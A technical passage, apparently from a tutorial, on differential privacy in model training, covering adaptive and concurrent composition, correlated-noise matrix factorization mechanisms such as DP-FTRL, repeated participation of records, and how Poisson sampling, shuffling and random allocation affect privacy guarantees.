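If every count and every gradient has fresh noise, the ordinary adaptive composition theorem covers training in which inputs depend on earlier outputs. Each release is a separate mechanism, and the adversary may choose them in any order. The noise on the gradients must scale with the clip norm, which is allowed because the clip norm depends only on noisy counts that are already public.

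The argument does not cover mechanisms that keep a secret state between releases. One example is the sparse vector technique, which compares a long series of queries with a noisy threshold and reports when one exceeds it. Its privacy guarantee covers the whole series of queries and answers. Counting the privacy loss of each of q answers separately would multiply ε by about q and defeat the technique's purpose.

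Suppose an adversary queries one such mechanism, then another, and then returns to the first. Its new queries may depend on what it learned about the same data from the second. The first mechanism's privacy proof covers only adversaries that interact with that mechanism alone, so it isn't obvious that the guarantee still holds.

Vadhan and Wang (2021), in *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy*, proved that for pure DP, interleaving questions to several mechanisms gives the same total privacy loss as if each mechanism had given a single answer. Lyu (2022), in *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy*, extended this to approximate DP. The proof replaces each mechanism with one noisy bit about which of two candidate datasets was used. With probability δ the bit reveals the dataset for certain, and otherwise it is right with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Someone who has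 this bit and knows both candidates can simulate the entire interaction with the mechanism without any more information about which dataset was used. Running k mechanisms therefore reveals no more than k noisy bits drawn at the start, so the order of the questions doesn't matter.

In both results, each mechanism's dataset stays fixed once it starts. Henzinger and colleagues also allow the adversary to add data along the way, mixing updates and queries to different mechanisms in any order. The usual composition bound still holds under these conditions:

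- Each mechanism is private by itself against an adversary that chooses both its queries and its updates adaptively.
- The two versions of the data sent to each mechanism always remain neighbouring.
- The privacy parameters are fixed in advance, or a valid filter controls them.

The mechanisms also share no hidden state, so one can affect another only through the adversary. For Gaussian DP, the proof assumes that each mechanism has finitely many possible messages and a limit on the number of queries. Real software meets this condition because it stores numbers with finite precision.

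When a company runs a separate mechanism for each group of people, approximate DP can fail because an adversary may wait for a warning before placing the changed record. Henzinger and colleagues prove that this failure cannot happen if every mechanism receives its whole dataset at the start. Whether a mechanism has the changed record is then settled before it releases anything, and the number of unaffected mechanisms does not add to the privacy loss.

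They also give three rules for building a larger mechanism out of private parts. A training program is an example, with one part that releases gradients and another that estimates the clip norm:

1. **Control.** Only released outputs may determine which part runs next and when the program publishes something.
2. **Output.** Everything the program publishes must be computed from the parts' released outputs.
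3. **Inputs.** With those outputs fixed, neighbouring training sets must give each part neighbouring inputs.

A program that follows these rules is as private as its parts running side by side. It can update the clip norm after every tenth step without breaking the first rule. If it instead updates the norm whenever the raw gradients look unusually long, it breaks that rule even if both parts add the right amount of noise, because the timing of the update depends directly on private data.

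## Noise correlated across steps

DP-SGD draws fresh noise at every step, and all of it stays in the running sums that form the model. A correlated noise mechanism subtracts part of the earlier noise at later steps, which makes the running sums more accurate. The adaptive composition theorem does not cover such a mechanism, but a different theorem does when the noise is Gaussian.

### Cancelling half of the previous noise

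Suppose a mechanism draws two independent Gaussian noise vectors, z₁ and z₂, and releases

a₁ = g₁ + z₁,

a₂ = g₂ + z₂ − z₁/2.

The second running sum is a₁ + a₂ = g₁ + g₂ + z₁/2 + z₂, so half of z₁ has disappeared from it.

This cancellation costs some privacy. The gradient g₁ does not appear in the formula for a₂, but z₁ does, and z₁ = a₁ − g₁. Substituting this gives

a₂ = g₂ + g₁/2 − a₁/2 + z₂.

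Once a₁ is public, the mean of a₂ contains half of g₁. The first record therefore leaks twice, at full size in a₁ and at half size in a₂. This is why cancelling half of the old noise made the second releases differ in the earlier two-step example.

An engineer who analysed the steps one at a time would miss this. With the past outputs fixed, replacing the first record does not change g₂, so step 2 seems to add no privacy loss for that record.

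To find the actual privacy loss, we add a₁/2 to a₂, which gives g₁/2 + g₂ + z₂. Anyone who has seen a₁ can compute this sum from a₂ and recover a₂ from the sum, so the mechanism reveals as much as releasing g₁ + z₁ and g₁/2 + g₂ + z₂, which have independent noise. Replacing the first record moves these by at most 2 and 1, so the squared sensitivity is 5 instead of 4. To keep μ at 1/σ, the variance of z₁ and z₂ must therefore grow by a factor of 1.25. The table gives variances in units of (2σ)², the variance that DP-SGD adds at each step.

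| | Independent noise | Half of z₁ cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Each fresh noise vector | 1 | 1.25 |
| First running sum | 1 | 1.25 |
| Second gradient | 1 | 1.5625 |
| Second running sum | 2 | 1.5625 |

With σ = 5, the standard deviation of the noise in the second running sum falls from 14.1 to 12.5, but everything else gets noisier, including both individual gradients. If the mechanism cancels a fraction λ of z₁, the variance of the noise in the second running sum is proportional to (1 + λ²)(1 + (1 − λ)²), which is smallest at λ = 1/2.

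In a longer run, the mechanism can cancel a fraction λ of the previous step's noise at every step. The first record then leaks at sizes 1, λ, λ² and so on. Pillutla and colleagues calculate that after n steps the noise in the last running sum has variance

(1 − λ²ⁿ)/(1 − λ²) · (1 + (n − 1)(1 − λ)²)

in the same units. For 100 steps with λ = 0.9, this is about 10.5 instead of 100. With σ = 5, the standard deviation falls from 100 to 32. Cancelling more is not always better, because the variance climbs back to 100 as λ approaches 1. The leak is also larger than in the two-step case. An engineer who ignored it and left the fresh noise at standard deviation 10 would report μ = 0.2 when the true value is about 0.46.

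### Writing the noise as a factorization

A matrix notation covers all such schemes at once. Let G be the matrix whose rows are the gradients g₁ to gₙ, and let A be the matrix with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it. The rows of AG are then the running sums. A correlated noise mechanism factorizes A as A = BC and releases

B(CG + Z) = AG + BZ,

where the entries of Z are independent normal variables with equal variance. Multiplying by C mixes the gradients before the noise goes in, and multiplying by B turns the noisy mixtures into running sums.

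The privacy guarantee depends only on C, because multiplying CG + Z by B is post-processing. Replacing the record used at step t changes row t of G by a vector of length at most 2, so CG changes by at most 2 times the norm of column t of C. If each entry of Z has standard deviation 2σ times the largest column norm of C, then CG + Z is a single Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1/σ for fixed streams.

In the two-step example, A has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), while B and C both have rows (1, 0) and (1/2, 1), so each is a square root of A. The first column of C has norm √1.25, which accounts for the extra noise. The optimiser receives noisy gradients, the rows of G + C⁻¹Z, rather than running sums. C⁻¹ has rows (1, 0) and (−1/2, 1), so the second step cancels half of the noise added at the first.

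DP-SGD is the case where C is the identity matrix. At the other extreme, C = A adds fresh noise to each finished running sum. A record from step 1 is part of all n sums, so this noise needs a standard deviation √n times as large. Both choices leave noise of variance n in the last sum. A good factorization leaves far less. According to Pillutla and colleagues, the best one keeps the standard deviation of the noise below 1 + ln(n)/π in every running sum, in units of 2σ, and no factorization can keep it below ln(2n + 1)/π in all of them. With independent noise, the corresponding figure is √n.

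Other optimisers need a different A. Denisov and colleagues show how to include momentum, in which each update also contains a shrinking share of earlier gradients. With momentum 0.9 and a learning rate of 1, the model after two steps is θ₀ − (1.9g₁ + g₂), so A has rows (1, 0) and (1.9, 1). A can also represent learning rates that change over time, provided the engineer fixes the schedule in advance. Optimisers do not fit this form if the weights they give to gradients depend on the outputs.

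### The binary tree and DP-FTRL

The first correlated noise mechanism is older than this application of matrices. Both Dwork and colleagues in 2010 and Chan, Shi and Song in 2011 used a binary tree to release running counts. For four gradients, the tree has seven nodes:

- the four gradients g₁, g₂, g₃ and g₄,
- the two pairs g₁ + g₂ and g₃ + g₄,
- the total g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄.

The mechanism adds independent noise to each node once, then builds every running sum from as few nodes as possible. For example, the third sum adds the noisy value of g₁ + g₂ to the noisy value of g₃. In matrix form, C has seven rows, one for each node, and the entries of B are zeros and ones. The noise in the running sums is correlated because several sums use the same noisy node.

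When n is a power of two, each gradient is part of log₂ n + 1 nodes, so the squared sensitivity grows by that factor. A running sum combines at most log₂ n nodes. For 1,024 steps, the noise variance in a running sum is therefore at most 10 · 11 = 110 units, compared with 1,024 for independent noise.

The tree's structure makes a proof for adaptive streams fairly simple. The mechanism can release each noisy node as soon as the last gradient in that node has arrived. If each record is used once and all the outputs so far are fixed, the adversary's ordinary items are the same on both sides of the game. A node that contains the changed gradient then differs by the difference between the two challenge items, and every other node is identical. Since each node has its own noise, releasing it is an ordinary Gaussian mechanism whatever the earlier outputs were. At most log₂ n + 1 nodes contain the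 changed gradient, so the Gaussian filter rule from the previous section bounds the total. The running sums are post-processing of the noisy nodes. Denisov and colleagues credit Smith and Thakurta with observing that the tree allows such a proof, and Jain and colleagues with making it formal.

DP-FTRL, from *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*, applies the tree to the gradients of a deep network. The name comes from an algorithm called "follow the regularized leader", which chooses each new model θ to minimise

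s · θ + ‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2η),

where s is the sum of all gradients so far. If θ can be any vector, the minimum is at θ₀ − ηs, which is exactly the model that SGD would reach. Plain DP-FTRL is therefore SGD with tree noise in its running sums.

DP-FTRL also uses a refinement by James Honaker that exploits redundancy in the tree. The tree has a noisy node for the sum g₁ + g₂, with noise of variance v, but adding the noisy g₁ and the noisy g₂ gives a second estimate, with variance 2v. Averaging the two estimates with weights 2/3 and 1/3 reduces the variance to 2v/3. This changes B but not C, so the privacy guarantee stays the same. In simulated training of a next-word model on Stack Overflow posts, the refinement made it possible to reach 23% test accuracy with a noise multiplier of 0.387 instead of 0.268, and 24.5% with 0.149 instead of 0.067. Because C is the same in both versions, μ falls by factors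 of about 1.4 and 2.2 at these accuracies.

The next table compares the standard deviation of the noise in the least accurate running sum when σ = 5 and the run uses each record once. The tree does not include Honaker's refinement.

| Noise | 1,024 steps | 1,048,576 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 320 | 10,240 |
| Cancelling a fraction 1 − 1/√n of the previous noise | 57 | 320 |
| Binary tree | 105 | 205 |
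| Best factorization | between 24 and 32 | between 46 and 54 |

Cancelling part of the previous noise works better than the plain tree for up to around 100,000 steps, and few private training runs are that long. Both methods perform well below the best factorization, which is found by numerical optimisation. A matrix C found this way may lack the tree's convenient structure. Its first row may include gradients from the end of the run, in which case a proof that goes through the rows of CG + Z in order cannot start.

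### The transfer theorem for Gaussian noise

Denisov and colleagues proved in 2022 that the structure of B and C does not matter as long as the noise is Gaussian. In the notation used here, their theorem is as follows.

Let A be an invertible lower-triangular matrix fixed in advance, and let A = BC be any factorization into square matrices. Suppose that ‖C(G − H)‖ ≤ κ for all neighbouring streams G and H, where the norm treats the matrix as one long vector. Let the entries of Z be independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation κσ. Then the mechanism that releases the rows of B(CG + Z) one at a time is 1/σ-GDP for adaptive streams, just as it is for fixed ones. The corresponding (ε, δ)-DP and zCDP guarantees also hold for adaptive streams with the same parameters.

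If the run uses each record once, κ is twice the largest column norm of C. The same theorem holds when a record is used more than once, but with a different κ.

The mechanism can always produce its outputs on time, even if C mixes in future gradients. It releases AG + BZ, and row t of AG needs only the gradients up to step t, while the noise BZ does not depend on the data at all. The difficulty is only in the proof, which has five steps:

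1. **Factorize B.** Write B = LQ, where L is lower-triangular and Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Every square matrix has a factorization of this kind. Since A is invertible, B and L are too.
2. **Absorb the rotation into the noise.** The mechanism adds the noise BZ = LQZ to AG. Independent Gaussian noise of equal variance has the same distribution in every direction, so QZ has the same distribution as Z. A mechanism that adds LZ to AG therefore gives every adversary the same distribution of views. This is true in the adaptive game as well, because the noise does not depend on the items.
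3. **Check the order of the inputs.** Since A = BC = LQC, the new mechanism releases L(QCG + Z). The matrix QC equals L⁻¹A, a product of two lower-triangular matrices, so it is lower-triangular. Row t of QCG therefore depends only on the gradients up to step t.
4. **Apply the Gaussian claim for adaptive inputs.** Consider releasing the rows of QCG + Z one at a time, each with its own noise. With the earlier outputs fixed, the two sides' versions of row t are some definite distance dₜ apart, so releasing row t is μₜ-GDP with μₜ = dₜ/(κσ). These distances may depend on earlier outputs, but their squares always add up to ‖QC(G − H)‖². A rotation preserves length, so this equals ‖C(G − H)‖², which is at most κ². In every run of the game, the μₜ² therefore add up to at most 1/σ², and the Gaussian filter rule makes the whole release 1/σ-GDP.
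5. **Multiply by L.** This is post-processing, and it can happen row by row because L is lower-triangular.

In the two-step example, B is already lower-triangular, so no rotation is needed. The rows of CG + Z are g₁ + z₁ and g₁/2 + g₂ + z₂. Replacing the first record changes the first row by at most 2 and the second by at most 1, as before.

The same argument works if C has more rows than columns, as the tree's C does. Q then has fewer rows than columns and acts as a rotation followed by a projection. A projection cannot lengthen C(G − H), so the bound κ still holds.

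The proof also shows that any factorization has a lower-triangular equivalent with the same output distribution. General matrices therefore add no new mechanisms, but an engineer can optimise without the lower-triangular constraint and convert the result afterwards. Using general matrices also let Denisov and colleagues test a version of the tree that weights every node optimally, including nodes that contain later gradients.

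### A matrix that seems to need future gradients

To illustrate the rotation step, let C be 1/√2 times the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The first row of CG is then (g₁ + g₂)/√2. The mechanism cannot compute this at step 1 because the adversary chooses g₂ only after seeing the first output.

To get running sums, B must be AC⁻¹, which is 1/√2 times the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (2, 0). The mechanism then releases

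g₁ + (z₁ − z₂)/√2,

g₁ + g₂ + √2 · z₁.

Neither output needs a gradient from the future. If z₁ and z₂ have variance 1 in each coordinate, the noise terms have variances 1 and 2 and a covariance of 1. Under DP-SGD, the running sums have noise z₁ and z₁ + z₂, which have the same variances and covariance. These determine the distribution of Gaussian noise with mean zero, so the mechanism that seemed impossible to analyse step by step has exactly the same output distribution as the running sums of DP-SGD. In the proof, L is A, Q is C⁻¹, and QC is the identity matrix.

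### Why the rotation fails for other noise

With Laplace noise, the same C gives a different mechanism from adding independent noise at each step. Suppose gradients have one coordinate, and z₁ and z₂ are independent Laplace variables of scale b. The first step adds u = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, and the second adds v = (z₁ + z₂)/√2. Then u and v are uncorrelated but not independent. They would be independent if z₁ and z₂ were Gaussian.

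The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is proportional to exp(−(|z₁| + |z₂|)/b), and |z₁| + |z₂| equals √2 times the larger of |u| and |v|. Given u, v is therefore equally likely to take any value between −|u| and |u|, and its density falls off exponentially outside that range. When the first noise is large, the second is more spread out. QZ no longer has the same distribution as Z, so step 2 of the proof fails.

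The privacy guarantee also changes. Replacing the first record changes each entry of CG by up to √2, so the L1 distance is up to 2√2 instead of 2. At the same scale b, ε is 2√2/b, which is 41% more than the 2/b of independent Laplace noise. With Gaussian noise, the choice between these two matrices makes no difference.

The Laplace mechanism is still safe on adaptive streams because it is pure DP on fixed streams, and pure DP always carries over with the same ε, for any B and C. A smaller ε proved for fixed streams by allowing δ above 0 may not carry over, so it needs a separate argument. One option is to choose a lower-triangular C and add independent noise to every row of CG, as the tree does. Adaptive composition or a privacy filter can then handle the rows one at a time, whatever the noise distribution. Adding noise to the data is not enough by itself to make such a guarantee carry over,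 as the example of Gaussian-looking noise with a weak direction showed.

Real software does not quite meet the theorem's assumptions either, because computers round the noise they draw. Denisov and colleagues warn that production systems must account for this rounding.

### A restatement for training

In their 2025 tutorial, Pillutla and colleagues restate the result in a form closer to a training program. In their Theorem 1.11, a procedure computes a function of the dataset and the models so far at each step, adds fresh Gaussian noise, and chooses the next model from what it has released. By the theorem, this procedure has the same Gaussian DP guarantee as one whose models are fixed beforehand. As before, sensitivity is calculated by comparing two neighbouring datasets at the same sequence of models.

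DP-SGD fits this directly, with the clipped gradient as the function. For correlated noise, the function at step t is row t of CG, a weighted sum of the clipped gradients so far. Theorem 1.14 guarantees that all noisy gradients and models together are 1/σ-GDP if C is invertible and lower-triangular, the clip norm is 1, the run uses each record once, and the fresh noise has standard deviation 2σ times the largest column norm of C. In the two-step example with σ = 5, the fresh noise needs a standard deviation of 11.2 for μ = 0.2.

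This version does not need the rotation because C is lower-triangular from the start. Restricting C this way does not worsen the achievable privacy or accuracy, because converting a general factorization to this form preserves both.

### Measured gains in training

Pillutla and colleagues isolate the effect of correlation in a simple simulation. They run 40 steps of gradient descent in two dimensions on a linear loss, whose true gradient is (−1, 0) everywhere, and compare independent noise with correlated noise from an optimised factorization at the same privacy level. Correlated noise raises the average error in individual gradients from 1.10 to 1.70 but lowers the average error in their running sums from 6.02 to 2.34, so the models stay much closer to the path without noise.

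Accurate running sums should also help real training. For convex losses, Denisov and colleagues bound the average excess loss during training, and the bound's only noise term is proportional to the root mean squared noise in the running sums. In 2022, they tested their factorizations on next-word prediction with data from 342,477 Stack Overflow users. Training lasted 2,048 rounds, each user took part in at most one, and the privacy guarantee covered all of a user's data. After tuning each method, they repeated the training 11 times with the best settings.

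At ε = 18.9, their best setup closed more than two thirds of the accuracy gap between tree-based DP-FTRL, the previous best single-pass method, and training without privacy. Better correlations account for only part of this gain, because the setup also used a learning rate that fell over the last 512 rounds, and 167 users per round instead of 100. An ε of 18.9 is a weak privacy guarantee, but they extrapolate that the same accuracy would be possible at ε = 1.36 and δ = 10⁻⁷ with ten times as many users, both overall and in each round.

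The factorizations from 2022 take a lot of memory and computation to run, because each step may need a combination of all earlier noise vectors, each with one number per model parameter. This was manageable for the model of about four million parameters used in the 2022 experiments. For a model with a billion parameters, storing 2,048 noise vectors at four bytes per number would take about 8 terabytes. Recent work therefore limits how many steps back the cancellation reaches.

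*DP-λCGD* (2026) returns to the simplest scheme, which cancels a fraction λ of the previous step's noise. It needs almost no more memory than DP-SGD, because the program can regenerate the old noise from the state of its random number generator. The method improves on DP-SGD in experiments, but the λ that minimises the error in the running sums does not always give the most accurate model.

*Beyond Square Roots* (Kalinin, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to several earlier steps. Its method has a parameter γ between 0 and 1, where 0 gives DP-SGD and 1 cancels the previous noise completely. For γ = 0.7 and a memory of three old noise vectors, each step cancels 70%, 10.5% and about 4.5% of them, starting with the most recent. With γ = 1/2, the fractions come from the square root of A and begin with 1/2, 1/8 and 1/16. The square root works well with a long memory, but a larger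 γ is better with a short one.

The experiments involved training an image classifier on two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and fine-tuning a language model, BERT-Base, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each experiment was run three times, and the privacy settings were five values of ε from 0.5 to 8 with δ = 10⁻⁵. The comparison included DP-SGD and several correlated noise methods. Methods that limit how many old noise vectors they store were tested with limits of three and 63.

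On the images, the new method was more accurate than the alternatives when ε was large. When ε was small, it was about as good as similar methods with limited memory, and only BLT, which keeps running mixtures of old noise in a few buffers, did better. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, storing more than one old noise vector was substantially more accurate than storing only one. On the film reviews, all methods performed about equally well, and Kalinin and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from the differences.

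The best correlation also depends on the optimiser. *MOMENT-DP* (Gupta and Viswanadha, 2026) compared nine noise mechanisms on private logistic regression, a simple classification model, with ε = 4 and 30 runs for each setting. One mechanism, NoiseCurve, adapts the noise to the curvature of the loss but assumes an optimiser without momentum. It came a close second without momentum, but with momentum 0.9 it came last under all three learning rate schedules. Under a constant learning rate, its excess loss was 0.106, compared with 0.084 for the best mechanism.

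Gupta and Viswanadha found no such reversal in a small neural network. In five runs on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps each, the best and worst mechanisms differed in accuracy by only 0.29 to 0.48 percentage points, depending on the optimiser settings. They regard this as a limit of their approximation in a short run, not as evidence that momentum is irrelevant to private training of neural networks.

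## Records used in several steps or in randomly chosen steps

When a training run passes over the data several times, the sensitivity bound κ in the Gaussian transfer theorem must cover every combination of changes that one record can cause. Many runs also use randomly chosen batches. Keeping the choices secret can make the privacy guarantee much stronger, but whether the stronger guarantee holds under adaptivity depends on how the program chooses the batches.

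### Patterns of use and the worst direction

A record's participation pattern is the set of steps that use it. *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning* (Choquette-Choo, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) defines neighbouring streams through a list of allowed patterns, such as {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6} for three passes over the same two batches. Two streams are neighbours if they differ only in the steps of one allowed pattern, by at most 2 in each step. The sensitivity is the largest value of ‖C(G − H)‖ over all neighbouring streams G and H.

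The direction of the gradient changes matters as well as their size. In the two-step mechanism that cancels half of the first noise vector, C has rows (1, 0) and (1/2, 1). If both steps use the changed record and the two gradients change by d₁ and d₂, the rows of CG change by d₁ and d₁/2 + d₂.

| d₁ | d₂ | Change in row 1 | Change in row 2 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
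| 2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 5 |

The noise has to be large enough for a squared sensitivity of 13. An engineer who treated the two uses as separate releases would add their squared sensitivities, 5 and 4, and set the noise for 9. The true μ would then be 20% higher than the reported one.

The worst case, in which the gradient changes all have the same sign, can occur even with a simple loss. With the loss ½(θ − x)², replacing the record 0.8 by −0.8 increases the gradient by 1.6 at every value of θ.

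### Changes chosen along the way

Letting the adversary choose d₂ after seeing the first output does not weaken the guarantee. In the example, the first release uses 4 units of a privacy budget of 13. With that output fixed, the second release uses either 9 units or 1, depending on which d₂ the adversary picks. The total never exceeds 13, so the Gaussian filter rule covers every strategy. A budget of 9, the average of 13 and 5, would not be enough, because the adversary can choose d₂ = 2 every time.

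Longer runs work the same way, so Choquette-Choo and colleagues can reuse the proof by Denisov and colleagues and change only the sensitivity. The resulting guarantee holds for adaptive streams.

Calculating the sensitivity is harder than it was for a single use. If cₜ is column t of C, the squared sensitivity is at most the largest value, over all allowed patterns, of

4 · Σ |cₛ · cₜ|,

where s and t run over all steps in the pattern. In the example this gives 4 · (1.25 + 1 + 2 · 0.5) = 13. The bound is exact if none of these inner products is negative. Otherwise the exact calculation can be NP-hard, even for a model with one parameter, and the answer for one parameter may be too small for longer vectors. Choquette-Choo and colleagues had conjectured that one parameter was always enough before they found a counterexample. When they optimise C, they avoid the problem by requiring the inner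 products to be non-negative.

### Keeping uses apart

Two uses of a record interact less the more steps separate them. In the scheme that cancels 90% of the previous step's noise, columns of C that are b steps apart have an inner product of about 0.9ᵇ times their squared norm. The table shows how much larger μ is for two uses than for one, with the same noise.

| Steps from one use to the next | Factor by which μ grows |
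|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 1.41 |

At 100 steps, the factor is practically √2, the same as with independent noise.

Without any gap between a record's uses, correlated noise may not help. If both steps of a two-step run use the record and the mechanism cancels a fraction λ of the first noise vector, the noise variance in the second running sum is proportional to 4 + λ⁴. This is smallest at λ = 0, which is DP-SGD. Pillutla and colleagues prove more generally that, for one-parameter models, no factorization has a smaller worst-case error in the running sums than independent noise if a record may appear in every step.

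In a data centre, an engineer can enforce a gap between uses of a record by shuffling the data once and using the same order in every pass. A fresh shuffle for each pass could put a record in the last batch of one pass and the first batch of the next. Pillutla and colleagues list tight sensitivity bounds for repeated shuffling as an open problem. One workaround is to restart the noise with each pass. Adaptive composition then covers the whole run, and k passes multiply μ by √k, but noise from one pass can no longer cancel noise from another.

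Phones do not come online in a fixed order, so federated learning uses a looser rule. Each phone records the last step in which it took part and waits at least b steps before taking part again. With 2,000 steps and b = 400, a phone can take part at most five times. The number of allowed patterns can grow like nᵏ, which is too many to check individually. But if each gradient enters at most b consecutive rows of CG, a phone's contributions that are at least b steps apart have no rows in common, so a short dynamic program can find the worst pattern.

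Kalinin and colleagues work out in *Back to Square Roots* how accurate such mechanisms can be. They consider runs in which a record may return every b steps, for k = n/b uses in total. For SGD without weight decay, the root mean squared error in the models must grow at least as fast as

√k · log n + k,

and their factorization matches this rate up to a constant. It cancels noise from a limited number of recent steps, on the order of b · log b. The k term is unavoidable because k uses of one record can move the last running sum by 2k, and much smaller noise could not hide that. With weight decay, old gradients fade, and the error grows only like √k. For independent noise without weight decay, it grows like √(kn). With n = 2,000 and k = 20, the two expressions are about 54 and 200, but they leave out constants, so the ratio is only a rough guide. The proof treats the gradients as fixed, and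 the transfer theorem extends the privacy guarantee to adaptive ones.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested repeated use of records by training a next-word prediction model on Stack Overflow data. They made six passes over the data, with 1,000 users per round and 342 rounds between one user's contributions. At ε = 8.8 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the model's accuracy came within 2% (relative) of the accuracy reached without privacy.

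### When participation depends on outputs

A phone might join only after it receives a certain model. The existing guarantee covers this case if the decision to join depends only on released outputs and on things unrelated to the owner's data, such as battery level. With the outputs fixed, the phone then contributes in the same steps under either version of the owner's data. The participation pattern is set only during the run, but κ already covers every allowed pattern.

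The decision to take part could also depend on the data. For example, a phone might join only if the current model predicts its owner's text badly. With a minimum gap of 4, the phone might contribute in steps 1 and 5 with one version of its data and in steps 3 and 7 with the other. The streams then differ in steps 1, 3, 5 and 7, which is not an allowed pattern. Choquette-Choo and colleagues exclude this case by defining neighbouring streams to share one pattern.

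The same noise is still enough. We count an absent phone as sending a zero gradient. Each version's own gradients have norm at most 1 and follow an allowed pattern, so they contribute at most κ/2 to CG. By the triangle inequality, the two versions' contributions differ by at most κ, and the transfer theorem applies as before.

This argument requires that one phone's decision affect other phones only through released outputs. A server that accepts the first 1,000 phones to report breaks this condition. If one more phone joins early, the server turns away another, which may then contribute in a different step. The server should also divide the sum of gradients by a fixed number instead of the number of phones that joined, because that count may depend on private data. The guarantee covers only the mechanism's outputs, so someone watching the network may still see which phones took part.

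### Secret batches with fresh draws

So far, the adversary could know which steps use which records. If the batches are random and secret, the adversary must consider that a step may not have used a given record.

The stream game cannot describe this, because its adversary supplies the gradients. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) instead uses adaptive batch linear queries. The dataset is fixed. At each step, the adversary looks at the earlier outputs and chooses a function that maps every record to a vector of norm at most 1. The mechanism applies the function to each record in a secret batch and releases the sum of the results with fresh Gaussian noise. In DP-SGD, the function computes a record's clipped gradient at the current model.

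For the rest of this section, the two datasets being compared differ in one record, which is real in one and blank (with a zero gradient) in the other, as is usual in work on random batches. The largest change in a sum is then 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. An (ε, δ) guarantee under this definition implies (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ)-DP when one real record replaces another.

The simplest scheme is **Poisson sampling**, in which every step includes each record with probability q, independently of everything else. Suppose an output is at most e^ε times as likely with the record in the batch as without it. Since the record is in the batch only with probability q, the output is at most

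1 − q + q · e^ε

times as likely with the real record as with the blank. For ε = 1 and q = 0.01, this is about 1.017, so ε falls from 1 to 0.017. This effect is called privacy amplification. It is weaker for steps that are not very private to begin with, and at the same q an ε of 10 falls only to 5.4.

Poisson sampling is easy to combine with independent noise. Earlier outputs may reveal whether a record was in an earlier batch, but not whether it will be in the next one. Each step therefore has the same amplified guarantee whatever happened before, and adaptive composition gives a guarantee for the whole run. This result is proved for adaptive queries.

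However, the privacy calculation must use the actual sampling rate. If a server draws 1,000 phones from the 2,000 that check in for a round, q is 0.5 for those 2,000 phones, even if a million phones have the app.

### Shuffled batches

Most training programs shuffle the data and split it into batches of equal size, so each record appears exactly once per pass and the batches are not drawn independently.

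For example, suppose a dataset has two records and training takes two steps, using one record in each. The adversary knows that one record contributes −1 and that the other is either real, contributing 1, or blank. The noise has standard deviation 1. Before the first release, the second record is equally likely to be in either step. If the second record is real, a first output of 1.5 is e³ ≈ 20 times as likely when that record is in step 1 as when it is in step 2, so the probability that it is in step 2 falls to 5%. After a first output of −1.5, that probability would be 95%.

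Analysing step 2 with q = 1/2 would be wrong in both cases. When the probability is 95%, almost no secrecy is left, and an adaptive adversary can wait until then to make its most revealing query. Under Poisson sampling with q = 1/2, the probability would still be 50%.

The other record makes the problem worse. If it contributed 0 instead of −1, the first output of 1.5 would lower the probability only to 27%. Chua and colleagues identify this as the main weakness of shuffling. With fixed-size batches, the changed record displaces another, so the other records can reveal where it is.

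To measure the effect, they use a dataset in which every other record contributes −1, with the same query at every step. For one pass of 10,000 steps with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, they find the following values of ε:

| Batches | ε |
|---|---|
| Fixed order | about 10.997 |
| Shuffled | more than 10.994 |
| Poisson sampling | less than 1.96 |

In this case shuffling gains almost nothing over a fixed order. At σ = 1.3, ε is still much larger for shuffling (above 0.26) than for Poisson sampling (below 0.031).

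The lower bounds for shuffling use fixed queries, but they also limit the adaptive guarantee, since an adaptive adversary can ask fixed queries. Chua and colleagues prove that shuffling is never less private than a fixed order, even for adaptive queries, so the exact guarantee lies between these two bounds. They conjecture that their simple example is the worst case for all adaptive queries, which would give the exact guarantee for a single pass. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) still describes tight accounting for shuffling as an open problem.

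Poisson sampling gives a higher δ than a fixed order when ε is large enough, because it sometimes uses a record more than once. Over 10,000 steps with q = 1/10,000, it uses a given record more than once 26% of the time and leaves it out entirely 37% of the time.

Many published results come from shuffled training but report the ε of Poisson sampling. Abadi and colleagues acknowledged this mismatch in their 2016 work. Choquette-Choo and colleagues also used the Poisson figure for their shuffled DP-SGD baseline, and called it incorrect. This favoured the baseline, so their method's advantage is probably larger than the comparison shows.

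### Random allocation

Random allocation is a compromise between these schemes. For each record, the program picks k of the T steps at random, independently of all other records. The case k = 1 is also called balls-and-bins sampling, because it is like throwing each record into one of T bins. Each record is used a fixed number of times, as with shuffling, but its assignment to steps does not affect any other record's.

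Earlier outputs still change the odds of later selection, so one cannot analyse the steps separately. But a simulation of the whole run shows that adaptive queries reveal no more than fixed ones. For k = 1 it works as follows:

1. **Draw T numbers.** Each is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the record is real, add 1 to one of them, chosen at random. If it is blank, add nothing.
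2. **Allocate the other records.** The simulator knows all the data except whether the changed record is real or blank. It allocates the other records itself, which is possible because their allocation is independent.
3. **Produce the outputs in order.** At step t, the simulator computes the real record's clipped gradient at the current model. It places the t-th number along the direction of that gradient, draws fresh noise in all other directions and adds the other records' gradients.

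If the clipped gradient has norm r below 1, the simulator multiplies the number by r and adds noise to bring the variance back to σ². Its outputs have exactly the same distribution as those of a training run, whether the record is real or blank. Because post-processing cannot weaken privacy, the run is at least as private as the T numbers, which do not depend on the queries. For larger k, the first step adds 1 to each of k numbers.

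The simulation fails for shuffling because the batch with the changed record contains one fewer of the other records, and the simulator cannot identify that batch.

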